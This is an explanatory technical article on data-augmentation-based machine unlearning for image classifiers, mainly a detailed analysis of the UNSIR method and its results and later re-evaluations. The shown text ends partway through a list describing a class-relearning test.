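# Data augmentation for machine unlearning: UNSIR, GLI and DSMixup compared

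## What machine unlearning is and how altered data is used in it

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. Privacy law is the main reason for it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand that a company delete their personal data. If the company has trained a model on that data, erasing the files is not enough, because a neural network can memorise patterns from its training examples and later reveal them (Gogineni and Nadimi, 2025, *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*). *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical request, in which a user asks a company to remove their face from a face-recognition model. Unlearning is also used because outdated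 data can make predictions worse and because an attacker may have planted poisoned data in the training set, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024).

UNSIR (2021), DSMixup (2022) and GLI (2024) are unlearning methods for image classifiers that use altered training data. They differ in what they can remove, so they also have different criteria for success.

### The retrained model as reference

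An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image and puts out a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and horse. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss. For a single image it equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a p of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a p of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

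θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, and ∇L(θ) for the direction in which the loss L rises fastest.

A deletion request splits the training set D in two. The forget set, D_f, holds the data whose influence has to go, and the retain set, D_r, holds everything else. The cleanest response is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model has had no contact with the forget set, which makes it the reference for every cheaper method. Wang and colleagues write the aim of unlearning, in essence, as

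U(M, D, D_f) ≃ A(D \ D_f)

where A is the training procedure, M the original model and U the unlearning procedure. Editing the old model should lead to the same place as training without the data.

An unlearned model can't be expected to have the same parameters as a model retrained without the forget set. Training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order, so even two runs on identical data end up with different networks. Two networks can also compute identical functions with very different parameters, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Researchers therefore mostly compare the accuracy of the two models' predictions on the forget set, the retain set, and a test set of images that neither model trained on.

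Exact unlearning means retraining, in whole or in part, so that the resulting model has never trained on the forget set. Partial retraining requires preparation. SISA, for example, splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards held deleted data. Approximate unlearning edits the existing model until it behaves like the retrained one. This usually takes far less computation than exact unlearning but usually comes without a guarantee, so approximate methods have to be judged by tests.

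### Removing a class and removing single examples

Suppose a shelter has trained a classifier on 5,000 photos of each of ten kinds of animal, and it labels about 90% of new photos correctly. The shelter stops taking in cats and wants the classifier to forget that class, so all 5,000 cat photos go into the forget set. This is called class-level unlearning. A model retrained without those photos would have no examples labeled "cat" and would practically never give that answer, so its accuracy on cat photos should be near 0%.

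Suppose instead that the owners of 100 cats withdraw their photos, which calls for data-level unlearning. The other 4,900 cat photos stay, so a retrained model would still label about 90 of the 100 withdrawn cats correctly, as it would for any cats outside its training set. A method that pushed accuracy on those 100 photos down to zero would have failed, because the unusually low accuracy would itself be a trace of the withdrawn photos.

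Real measurements are similar to the invented ones. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) ran both kinds of deletion on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After retraining without one class, the error on that class was 100%. After retraining without 100 images of one class, the error on those images was 19.3%, compared with 14.6% on the test set. That difference is about one standard deviation between runs.

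In a larger experiment, Yoo, Han and colleagues (*PeriUn*, 2026) removed 3,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The retrained model labelled 92.55% of them correctly, compared with 92.13% of the test images and 99.55% of the retained ones. The original model had labelled more than 99% of its training images correctly, so perfect deletion lowers accuracy on the removed images by about seven points. The images most likely to turn from right to wrong were those the original model had classified with low confidence, near the border between two classes. Most of the images it had classified confidently stayed right.

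There is a simple reason why the forget-set and test-set figures agree. From the retrained model's side, a randomly chosen forget set is just another batch of unseen images. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, turn this into a bound on the gap between the two accuracies:

P(|Acc_test − Acc_forget| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2 |D_f| ε²)

With 3,000 forgotten images, the chance of a gap of three percentage points or more is below 1%. This bound applies only when the forget set is chosen at random. If the set consists of one person's photos or of unusually hard images, the right accuracy may be different, and retraining is the sure way to find it. Experimenters retrain for this purpose, but a company that uses approximate unlearning to avoid retraining won't have that accuracy figure for comparison.

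Class-level unlearning is easy to check by accuracy, but passing that check is weak evidence that a model has forgotten what it learned from the class. One baseline that Golatkar and colleagues tried deletes the class from the network's final layer and leaves the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it gave 100% error on the forgotten class, no error on the retained images and 21.0% error on the test set, compared with 21.1% for the retrained model. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, although the rest of the baseline's network still holds everything it learned from the deleted images. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports a similar result for actual unlearning methods, which forget a class mainly by realigning the final classifier, while the features that feed into it still separate the forgotten class from the others.

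These two tasks have several names. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls them "class-wise" and "random-subset" forgetting, while other papers use "instance-level" for the removal of single examples. In *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning with Data Augmentation*, which introduced GLI, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2024) prefer "task-agnostic" for the latter, because the classifier keeps its original job. They argue that class-level forgetting changes that job and makes no sense for a classifier with only two classes, such as one that separates diseased from healthy patients.

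### Gradient ascent and catastrophic unlearning

If gradient descent taught the model the forget set, the obvious way to undo the lesson is to run it backwards. This is gradient ascent on the forget set, or NegGrad:

θ ← θ + η ∇L_f(θ)

L_f is the average loss on the forget set. The only change from ordinary training is the plus sign. Each step makes the model slightly worse on the images it should forget.

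This can work tolerably for whole classes. In tests by Golatkar and colleagues, a version of it produced 100% error on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 20.2% on the test set, close to the retrained model. With only 100 images to forget, the same method left the error on them at zero, so by this measure the model had forgotten nothing. Yoo and colleagues got a similar result with their 3,000 images, on which accuracy was still 99.47% after gradient ascent.

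Stronger unlearning can instead damage the model. Choi and colleagues plotted a NegGrad run in which test accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 iterations. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried many settings on CIFAR-10 and found that most runs either barely changed the model or broke it.

The second outcome, in which the model loses knowledge it should keep, is called catastrophic unlearning. Wang and colleagues trace the term to Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, who warned in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (2020) that this loss can make a model useless. Choi and colleagues call it a "catastrophic model utility drop", where utility means accuracy on the task the model should still perform.

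The loss function is part of the explanation. Gradient descent cannot take −log p below zero, but gradient ascent can raise it without limit as p approaches zero, so the optimiser can always increase the loss by making the model's predictions worse. *Stable Forgetting* (2025), a paper on language models, proves that gradient ascent can make weights and gradients diverge in multilayer networks with cross-entropy loss.

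The method also has no built-in stopping point. According to Georgiev, Park and colleagues, a perfect unlearner would raise the loss on each image only as far as the retrained model's loss on that image. Nobody knows that value without retraining, and different images reach theirs at different times, so no single stopping time suits them all. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found runs that seemed to forget ten random images cleanly, but only by choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results.

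Unlearning also harms a network's performance on images similar to the deleted ones, because the network uses the same parameters for all images. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) analyses this effect for linear regression with one deleted example x_f. To leading order, the extra error on a retained example x_q, compared with retraining, is proportional to their squared inner product, ⟨x_q, x_f⟩². The paper reports the same pattern in a neural network after deleting the nines from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network loses more accuracy, relative to the retrained model, on digits that are closer to nine in its internal representation.

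Adding ordinary training steps on the retain set repairs some of this. In the CIFAR-10 test by Yoo and colleagues, combining ascent and descent gave 94.62% accuracy on the forget set and 91.52% on the test set, close to the results of retraining. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues were less favourable. Some of their combined runs forgot the data without breaking the model, but they took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) argue that the objective itself is at fault, because a model that does badly on an image does not necessarily behave like one that never trained on it.

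### Membership inference

Accuracy is a coarse measure, so most studies add a membership inference attack, a test that guesses from a model's outputs or losses whether an example was in its training data. The benchmark *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes a simple version, in which a small classifier, such as logistic regression, learns to tell two equally large sets of images apart by the model's loss on each image. If one set holds forgotten images and the other holds images that were never in training, good unlearning should leave the classifier at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Other versions also run the attack on the retrained model and report the gap, which catches methods that overshoot. Yoo and colleagues found a gap of 11 points for gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 and 33 points for a method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set. The random labels had pushed accuracy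 on the forgotten images down to 80.64%, well below the retrained model's 92.55%, which made those images stand out in a new way. A weak attack can also make a method look better than it is. When Hayes and colleagues had models forget 200 images of one CIFAR-10 class, a common attack's accuracy fell from over 78% before unlearning to below 55% after the best methods. A stronger attack, with a separate decision rule for each image, was considerably more successful against the same methods.

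### What altered data can do

Data augmentation means making new training examples by altering existing ones. A common form is to flip, crop or recolour a photo and keep its label, so that the classifier learns to ignore such differences. Unlearning research uses the term more loosely, to include images of pure noise.

Mixup is a form of augmentation that blends two examples:

x = λa + (1 − λ)b

Here a and b are two images, written as lists of pixel values, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, usually drawn at random from a Beta distribution. For example, three pixels of a cat photo might be a = (200, 40, 90), and the pixels in the same positions of a dog photo b = (100, 140, 90). With λ = 0.7, the first pixel of the mixture is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the whole mixture is (170, 70, 90). The labels are usually mixed with the same formula, so the new image counts as 70% cat and 30% dog.

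Unlearning methods can use altered data to damage what the model should forget, to protect what it should keep, or to reduce the computation needed for retraining. UNSIR learns noise that raises the model's loss for a class, trains the model on that noise to impair its recognition of the class, and then repairs the remaining classes with retained images. GLI, which removes individual images, uses altered data mainly for protection. It perturbs retained images away from the forgotten ones and trains the model on them, with an extra loss term that keeps each perturbed image in its own class. DSMixup is an exact unlearning method. Peng, Tang and Yang (2025) write in *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning* that it blends the shards of a training set into fewer mixed shards, which leaves less to retrain when a deletion request arrives.

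## UNSIR: forgetting a class by training on learned noise

Unlike gradient ascent, UNSIR (Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair) doesn't need the forget set. Tarun and colleagues designed it for a company that has already deleted the photos and must remove a whole class from the model trained on them. After learning the noise, UNSIR trains the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) to impair it and another to repair it.

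### The zero-glance condition

Tarun and colleagues assume that a user who withdraws data can demand two things: immediate deletion of the files, and removal within a set time of whatever the model learned from them. Once the files are gone, the company has only the trained model and the retained data to work with. They call this the zero-glance setting. The unlearning procedure may not use the forget set at all, even to compute a weight update. In symbols, the new weights are

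θ′ = U(f_θ, D_r_sub)

where f_θ is the trained model and D_r_sub is a small sample of the retain set. NegGrad breaks this rule. Full retraining obeys it, so the case for UNSIR over retraining rests on cost.

In *GENIU*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) distinguish zero-glance unlearning from the stricter zero-shot unlearning, in which the company has no original data of any kind. According to *Jellyfish* (2026), a zero-shot method called EMMN extends UNSIR to that case by replacing the retained images with a second kind of noise that minimises the loss for the remaining classes.

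### Learning the noise

The noise N starts as random numbers from a normal distribution, arranged in the shape of an input image. The optimiser then adjusts the pixels while the model's weights stay frozen, so as to solve

arg min over N of −L(f, y) + λ‖N‖

where f is the frozen model, y the label of the class to forget, L the classification loss and ‖N‖ the size of the noise. Because of the minus sign, minimising the whole expression pushes the loss up. If y is "cat", the result is an image that the model considers extremely unlikely to be a cat. The calculation needs the model and the word "cat" but no photo of one, which is how UNSIR meets the zero-glance condition.

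The second term is a penalty that keeps the pixel values from growing too large. Tarun and colleagues argue that without it, the model would associate high pixel values in general with the forgotten class. They set λ to 0.1 in all their main experiments, although the exact value seems to matter little. On ResNet18, a convolutional network, accuracy on the retained classes after unlearning was 67.03% with no penalty, 71.06% at λ = 0.1, 68.34% at λ = 1 and 70.96% at λ = 10. On AllCNN, a simpler convolutional network, leaving out the penalty made practically no difference (76.07% against 76.16%). Accuracy on the forgotten class was zero in all these runs.

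The model then trains on the noise, labeled as the class it should forget. The description of the impair step doesn't mention a label, but the section on the noise gives the goal as to "create a correlation between N and the unlearning class label", where N is the noise. For example, an animal shelter that wanted its classifier to forget cats would train it on images that the classifier scores as least likely to be cats, labeled "cat".

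Unlike NegGrad, UNSIR raises the loss only while it shapes the noise. It updates the weights with ordinary gradient descent, so the updates shrink as the model learns to classify the noise as "cat". UNSIR can still do a lot of damage, but it lacks NegGrad's built-in tendency to diverge.

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which Tarun and colleagues cite, provides some independent evidence that networks learn associations of this kind. It studied noise that makes personal photos useless as training data. Networks were robust to error-maximising noise that differed from image to image. When the noise was specific to a class, it correlated with the label, and the networks learned the noise instead of the real content. This support is indirect because those experiments added noise to real photos during normal training, whereas UNSIR uses pure noise on an already trained model.

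### Impair and repair

For CIFAR-10, Tarun and colleagues learned one batch of 256 noise images and copied it 20 times, which made 5,120 noise images. They added 1,000 real images from each retained class, or 9,000 in total when the model had one class to forget. The impair step is one epoch on this mixture at a learning rate of 0.02, and the repair step is one epoch on the real images alone at 0.01. Together they take fewer than 100 weight updates, on a model that had trained for 40 epochs.

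The number of retained images strongly affects accuracy on the retained classes. In one set of ResNet18 runs, unlearning with 50 images per class reduced this accuracy from 77.86% to 34.81%. The model kept 64.45% with 500 images per class and 74.03% with 3,000. *Supplementary Materials for CLUE* (2026) reports a later test on a small ResNet in which skipping the repair step reduced accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 images to 13.22%, compared with 99.69% for the retrained model.

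### A worked example with two classes

A very small invented model shows why training on the noise damages the right class, and why it damages other classes too. Let each image consist of two numbers. The classifier has weights (2, 0) for the class to forget and (0, 2) for the class to keep. It scores an image for each class by multiplying the matching entries and adding them up, and the softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities:

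p_forget = e^(s_forget) / (e^(s_forget) + e^(s_keep))

A typical image of the forgotten class is (1, 0). Its scores are 2 and 0, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 88%. A typical retained image is (0, 1), and the model also gives its correct class a probability of 88%.

The first step is to find the noise. The loss for the forgotten class rises fastest in the direction (−1, 1), away from that class's weights and towards the other class's. If the noise is (−1, 1), the scores are −2 and 2, the model gives the forgotten class a probability of 1.8%, and the loss is about 4. Doubling the noise to (−2, 2) would raise the loss to about 8. The loss would keep growing without limit as the noise grew, so the objective includes a penalty on the noise's size.

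Now impair the model with one step of gradient descent on (−1, 1), labelled as the forgotten class, at a learning rate of 1. For a softmax model with two classes, the step adds (1 − p) times the input to the weights of the labelled class and subtracts the same amount from the other weights, where p is the probability of the labelled class. Here 1 − p is 0.982, so the weights become

forget: (2, 0) + 0.982 × (−1, 1) = (1.018, 0.982)

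keep: (0, 2) − 0.982 × (−1, 1) = (0.982, 1.018)

The two sets of weights are now almost the same, and the model can barely tell the classes apart. Its confidence in the correct answer has fallen to 51% on both typical images. If the noise had instead been labeled as the retained class, which the model already predicted for it with 98% confidence, the step would have been about 50 times smaller and the model's confidence would have stayed at 88% on both images.

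The repair step trains on the retained image (0, 1) with its correct label, again at a learning rate of 1. The weights become (1.018, 0.491) and (0.982, 1.509).

| Stage | Confidence on forgotten image (1, 0) | Confidence on retained image (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88% | 88% |
| After impair | 51% | 51% |
| After repair | 51% | 73% |

Repair leaves confidence on the forgotten image, (1, 0), at 51% because the step changes only the second weight of each class, which that image doesn't use. Images in a real dataset do share nonzero features. If the retained image were (0.5, 1), the same repair step would lower confidence on the forgotten image to 39%.

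Something similar happens in the real networks. When Tarun and colleagues cut the learning rate of the impair step to 0.001, ResNet18 still recognised 72.06% of the forgotten class after that step. The repair step, which uses neither noise nor forgotten images, then reduced this to 0.80%. On AllCNN, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 77.00% to 3.35%. So the repair step can cause much of the forgetting. The noise probably contributes something, since plain fine-tuning on the retain set left ResNet18 with 24.55% accuracy on the forgotten class, but it is hard to say how much. Measuring its contribution would require a run with the same retained images and learning rate but no noise.

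### Results on CIFAR-10

Tarun and colleagues tested removing one, two, four and seven of the ten classes. UNSIR and retraining both brought accuracy on the forgotten classes to zero in every case, so the table gives relearn time and accuracy on the retained classes.

| Network and classes removed | Retain accuracy: original | Retrained | UNSIR | Relearn time in epochs: retrained | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
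| ResNet18, 1 | 77.86% | 78.32% | 71.06% | 77 | 90 |
| ResNet18, 2 | 78.00% | 79.15% | 73.61% | >100 | >100 |
| ResNet18, 4 | 81.42% | 85.88% | 76.63% | >100 | >100 |
| ResNet18, 7 | 79.36% | 91.39% | 82.86% | >100 | >100 |
| AllCNN, 1 | 82.64% | 85.90% | 73.90% | >100 | >100 |
| AllCNN, 2 | 84.27% | 85.21% | 80.76% | >100 | 74 |
| AllCNN, 4 | 87.06% | 91.86% | 80.21% | >100 | >100 |
| AllCNN, 7 | 83.30% | 94.47% | 85.21% | >100 | >100 |

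UNSIR's accuracy is between 4 and 12 percentage points below that of retraining. Tarun and colleagues observe that the repair works better as the number of forgotten classes grows, because accuracy gets closer to the original model's. That comparison is generous to UNSIR, since classification is easier with only three classes left, and the retrained model improves for the same reason. On ResNet18, the gap between UNSIR and retraining is 7.3 points with one class removed and 8.5 points with seven.

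The alternatives did worse than UNSIR. NegGrad reduced AllCNN's accuracy on the retained classes to 42.39% and still left 13.47% on the single forgotten class. Fine-tuning preserved accuracy on the retained classes but forgot too little, and almost nothing when there were seven classes to remove. Fisher forgetting, a method by Golatkar and colleagues, adds targeted noise to the weights. It reached zero accuracy on the forgotten class, but accuracy on the rest fell to 10.85% on ResNet18, about what random guessing would give.

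Relearn time is the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to match the original model's accuracy on the forget set, when each epoch trains it on 500 random images from the full training set. A quick recovery suggests that the network still held the information in some form. This can expose differences that accuracy misses. With two classes removed from ResNet18, NegGrad and UNSIR have similar accuracy, at 72.12% and 73.61% on the retained classes and almost zero on the forgotten ones. But the NegGrad model relearned the classes in 7 epochs, and the UNSIR model needed more than 100.

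A long relearn time is weaker evidence than a short one, though. With seven classes removed, NegGrad left AllCNN with 22.96% accuracy on the three retained classes, which is worse than random guessing, and this model also took more than 100 epochs to relearn. Relearn time can't distinguish a model that has forgotten a class from one that has lost the ability to learn it quickly. For the same reason, UNSIR's 90 epochs on ResNet18 aren't clearly better than the retrained model's 77. Tarun and colleagues treat higher as better, but if retraining is the reference, the right result would be about 77.

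The UNSIR paper also examines which classes the unlearned model predicts for forgotten images. If the model labeled every cat a dog, the pattern would reveal that it had once learned to group cats together. In the plots for UNSIR, the predictions for forgotten images spread over the remaining classes, much as they do for the retrained AllCNN.

The results for the weights are less clear. For ResNet18 with one class removed, the retrained model's weights were 81.96 away from the original ones. UNSIR's weights were 164.06 away from the original and 185.14 away from the retrained model's, so UNSIR ended further from the retrained model than it started. Tarun and colleagues argue that many different sets of weights can count as successfully unlearned, which is reasonable because training is random. However, they also write that a distance from the original much greater than the retrained model's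 may indicate an information leak, and UNSIR's distance was about twice the retrained model's.

The figures vary somewhat between experiments. In the main results, ResNet18 scored 71.06% after unlearning one class, with a standard deviation of 1.13 over three runs. In the test of how many retained images UNSIR needs, it scored 67.05% with the same 1,000 images per class. AllCNN scored 73.90% in one experiment and 76.16% in another, both with λ at 0.1. Differences of two or three points between settings are therefore probably weak evidence that one setting is better.

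Larger changes to the learning rate do affect accuracy. With an impair rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, ResNet18's accuracy on the retained classes after repair was 41.07%, compared with 71.47%. For AllCNN, a gentler repair rate of 0.001 kept 80.9% accuracy on the retained classes, about seven points more than the standard setting, with only 0.3% accuracy on the forgotten class. Tuning could therefore avoid some of UNSIR's accuracy loss. But tuning requires measuring how much the model has forgotten, and a company that has deleted the forget set would have to find other images of the class. Such images are easy to find for a class like cats, but awkward to collect when the class is the face of a person who has just asked the company to delete it.

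### CIFAR-100 and face recognition

CIFAR-100 has small photos like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. Tarun and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and fine-tuned them for five epochs. UNSIR used only 50 images per retained class, but it lost less accuracy than on CIFAR-10. After UNSIR removed one class, ResNet18 had 75.36% accuracy on the rest, compared with 78.37% for retraining. With 20 classes removed, the figures were 75.38% and 79.73%. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero in both cases. With 60 classes removed, the gap widened to about 8 points on ResNet18 and 11 on MobileNetv2, a compact network for phones.

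The learning rates used on the pretrained ResNet18 make these results harder to interpret. The impair step used 0.01 for the final layer and 0.0001 for all the others, so the final layer could change a hundred times faster. The repair step used 0.005 and 0.0001. Tarun and colleagues declined to compare UNSIR with simply deleting a class from the final layer, on the grounds that deletion removes no information from the model itself. But a procedure that concentrates its changes in the final layer may also leave much of that information in place, and the CIFAR-100 results report only accuracies, which cannot show whether UNSIR did so. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found that unlearning methods mostly realign the final classifier, which gives some reason to suspect that UNSIR did too.

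The face tests are closer to the case that motivated the method. They used VGGFace-100, a set of 100 people from the VGGFace2 collection. Each person is a class, so removing a person is class-level unlearning. Here UNSIR used 15 copies of the noise batch and 100 photos of each remaining person. The networks were ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

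| Network and people removed | Retain accuracy: original | UNSIR | Forget accuracy: original | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 1 | 80.63% | 72.79% | 94.00% | 3.00% |
| ResNet18, 20 | 81.15% | 73.26% | 78.45% | 0.15% |
| ResNet18, 40 | 81.31% | 78.66% | 79.18% | 6.71% |
| ResNet18, 60 | 81.30% | 79.16% | 80.03% | 8.62% |
| Vision Transformer, 1 | 91.53% | 82.90% | 74.22% | 4.81% |
| Vision Transformer, 20 | 91.52% | 85.21% | 91.30% | 26.00% |
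| Vision Transformer, 40 | 92.10% | 85.33% | 90.55% | 25.10% |
| Vision Transformer, 60 | 90.97% | 87.82% | 91.82% | 8.48% |

Retraining gave 0% accuracy on the removed people in every case. UNSIR mostly came close, but the Vision Transformer still identified 26% of the removed people's photos when 20 people were removed, and 25.10% when 40 were. A random guess among 100 people would be right 1% of the time. Tarun and colleagues describe the face results as good and single out the Vision Transformer's 8.48% with 60 people removed. They did not measure relearn time for the faces, because the Vision Transformer had been fine-tuned for only five epochs and they expected it to relearn quickly anyway.

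Another experiment measures ResNet18's accuracy at each stage as it forgets one person. The first row of the published table has its two columns swapped, as a comparison with the main face results shows. In the correct order, accuracy on the retained people fell from 80.63% to 53% after the impair step and rose to 72.79% after the repair step. Accuracy on the forgotten person went from 94% to 2% and then to 3%. The impair step is therefore far from selective, since it lowers accuracy on the other 99 people by about 28 percentage points, of which the repair step recovers about 70%.

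Running the impair step twice before a single repair step reduced accuracy on the forgotten person to 0%, but it rose back to 3% after repair. Two full cycles of impair and repair ended at 0%, with 70.86% accuracy on everyone else. So, at least when there is one person to forget, an extra cycle can remove the remaining accuracy on that person, while lowering accuracy on everyone else by about two points.

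### Speed

UNSIR's main advantage is speed. Retraining ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took Tarun and colleagues 617 seconds on a single graphics processor. UNSIR took just under 4 seconds: 1.1 seconds for 40 steps of noise optimisation, 1.70 seconds for the impair epoch and 1.13 seconds for the repair epoch. Fisher forgetting took more than two hours.

The paper contains two inconsistent sets of speed-up figures for UNSIR. The first, 154 times faster than retraining and 1,875 times faster than Fisher forgetting, fits the measured times. The second, a few sentences later, is 1,250 times for retraining and 125 times for Fisher forgetting. This can't be right, because Fisher forgetting was slower than retraining and should have the larger factor.

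The factor of about 150 is also specific to this test, in which retraining means 40 epochs from scratch. The saving should be smaller for a pretrained network that needs only five epochs of fine-tuning. UNSIR runs the impair and repair steps only once, regardless of how many classes it has to forget, but it learns separate noise for each class, so the amount of noise training grows with the number of classes.

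### The limits of the method

UNSIR removes whole classes. Tarun and colleagues put the deletion of random examples, or of part of a class, outside the scope of their work. UNSIR can't target particular examples because the objective for its noise contains the label "cat" but nothing about any particular cat. A request to forget 100 cats out of 5,000 would therefore produce the same noise as a request to forget all of them. Learning noise from the 100 photos would mean looking at them, which violates the zero-glance condition. *ViT-MUL* (2024) describes a version for individual data points that does use the data to forget, learning noise that differs from it as much as possible.

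UNSIR also has no proven bound on how much information can remain after deletion. Some methods for simple linear models have such a bound, but Tarun and colleagues note that these bounds don't carry over to their framework, and that highly sensitive applications may need a more formal assurance than their experiments provide. They did not analyse adaptive adversaries, who know exactly how UNSIR works and look for the traces it leaves. They also acknowledge that UNSIR trades accuracy for speed compared with retraining.

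Zhang and colleagues also point out a problem with unbalanced data. If the class to forget makes up most of the training set, the impair step removes much of what the model has learned, and the repair step may not be able to restore it. The CIFAR-10 experiments could not reveal this problem because all ten classes in that dataset are the same size.

Tarun and colleagues chose not to use membership inference attacks, citing research showing that they can be unreliable against deep networks. The concern is legitimate, but it leaves accuracy, relearn time, the spread of wrong answers, distances between weights, and heat maps of the image regions the network relies on as the evidence for forgetting. None of these directly tests whether an outsider could work out that a particular photo was in the training set.

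## How noise-based class forgetting fares in later tests

Other researchers have since run UNSIR on their own models, often with the membership inference attacks that Tarun and colleagues left out. The models usually keep most of their accuracy on the retained classes, but results differ on whether they forget the removed class at all.

### Removing a whole class

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, each with the settings from its original paper. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 93.24% test accuracy and then removed one class of 5,000 images. The UNSIR model still classified 70.46% of those images correctly, compared with 0% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on the retained training images stayed at 100%.

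UNSIR's higher test accuracy (89.21%, against 84.15% for the retrained model) is a symptom of the same failure. The removed class still makes up a tenth of the test set, so the retrained model's score implies about 93.5% accuracy on the other nine classes. UNSIR's extra points almost certainly come from images of the class it was supposed to forget.

Li and colleagues also measured what share of the forgotten images an attacker would take for images the model had never seen. With an attack based on the model's confidence in the correct class, the share was 0.30% for the original model, 88.42% after UNSIR and 100% after retraining. So UNSIR seems to have made the model much less confident about the removed class without stopping it from giving the right answer.

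Song, Yang and colleagues got the opposite result in *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access* (AAAI 2026). They introduced GFOES, a successor to UNSIR, and tested both methods with only 5%, 10% or 20% of the images from the classes to be kept. The tests removed between one and ten classes from an AllCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. After UNSIR, accuracy on the forgotten classes was 0% in all 18 settings. When UNSIR removed one CIFAR-10 class using 20% of the images from the other classes, accuracy on those other classes fell only from 90.23% to 86.94%.

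These results warrant some caution. The six forget-set accuracies for gradient ascent on Fashion-MNIST match the six on CIFAR-100 to two decimal places, although the images and networks are different. At least one set is probably a copying error. The UNSIR figures do not have this problem.

An older set of tests gave results closer to those in *MUBox*. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) removed single classes from CIFAR-100 and from CIFAR-20, which sorts the same photos into 20 broad groups. Their attack figure is the share of forgotten images that the attacker identifies as training data, so a high figure here is a bad sign if the retrained model's is low.

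| Network and class removed | Retain accuracy: retrained | UNSIR | Forget accuracy: original | UNSIR | Attack: retrained | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, rocket (CIFAR-100) | 72.83% | 73.89% | 80.90% | 28.66% | 1.04% | 1.94% |
| Vision Transformer, rocket (CIFAR-100) | 90.07% | 88.47% | 94.70% | 65.32% | 3.23% | 29.13% |
| Vision Transformer, baby (CIFAR-100) | 90.27% | 88.78% | 90.19% | 1.97% | 21.53% | 14.30% |
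| Vision Transformer, mushroom (CIFAR-100) | 90.02% | 88.44% | 94.88% | 83.94% | 0.70% | 21.33% |
| ResNet18, people (CIFAR-20) | 81.20% | 80.29% | 90.70% | 71.36% | 1.36% | 45.20% |
| Vision Transformer, people (CIFAR-20) | 94.54% | 92.74% | 98.54% | 93.09% | 1.56% | 63.42% |

Retraining brought accuracy on the removed class to zero in every case. UNSIR's accuracy on the retained classes stayed within two percentage points of retraining, but its forgetting ranged from nearly complete to almost none. Broad groups were harder to remove than narrow classes. Foster and colleagues tested five CIFAR-100 classes and five of the broader CIFAR-20 groups. After UNSIR, ResNet18 still correctly classified between 12% and 29% of the images in the classes, and between 47% and 71% in the groups. Each group has five times as many training images as a class, which may be part of the reason.

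Lost accuracy on the retained classes looks like a smaller problem in these results than in the original CIFAR-10 tests, but that may be because UNSIR was run too gently to change the model much. On ResNet18, five epochs of plain fine-tuning on the retained data made the model completely forget all five target classes from CIFAR-100, though its accuracy on the retained classes was about nine points lower than with retraining.

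The learning rate is a plausible cause. Tarun and colleagues used 0.02 for the impair step on CIFAR-10, and at 0.001 most of the forgetting happened only in the repair step. In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) ran UNSIR at 0.001 and cited the original paper for that value. Song and colleagues found that GFOES, which also trains on synthetic images labelled as the forgotten class, is very sensitive to this setting. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the forgotten class was 33.15% with a low rate throughout and 0% when the first phase used a rate ten times higher. Establishing whether the learning rate is the cause for UNSIR would require running it at several rates on the same well-trained model.

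### Traces that remain after forgetting

A network can score zero accuracy on a class and still retain much of what it learned about it. Song and colleagues plotted the features of their CIFAR-10 network, the numbers it computes just before the final layer, in two dimensions. After UNSIR, images of the forgotten class still formed their own cluster. The extended version of the paper, *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025), also measures how far the weights moved. UNSIR mainly changed the final layer, while GFOES and GKT, another successor, also changed the earlier layers. This fits the suspicion that UNSIR mostly trains the network to stop predicting the forgotten class's label.

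A cluster doesn't prove that the network remembers its training images, however. A network that has never seen a truck may still group trucks together, because it has learned about wheels and windscreens from cars. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, therefore compare each unlearned model with a retrained one. Their test tries to bring back a forgotten class without using any real images:

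1. Draw random feature vectors and let the model's final layer classify them.
2. Keep the predicted label for the vectors it classifies with high confidence, and relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class.
3. Train only the final layer on these vectors, then measure its accuracy on real images of the forgotten class.

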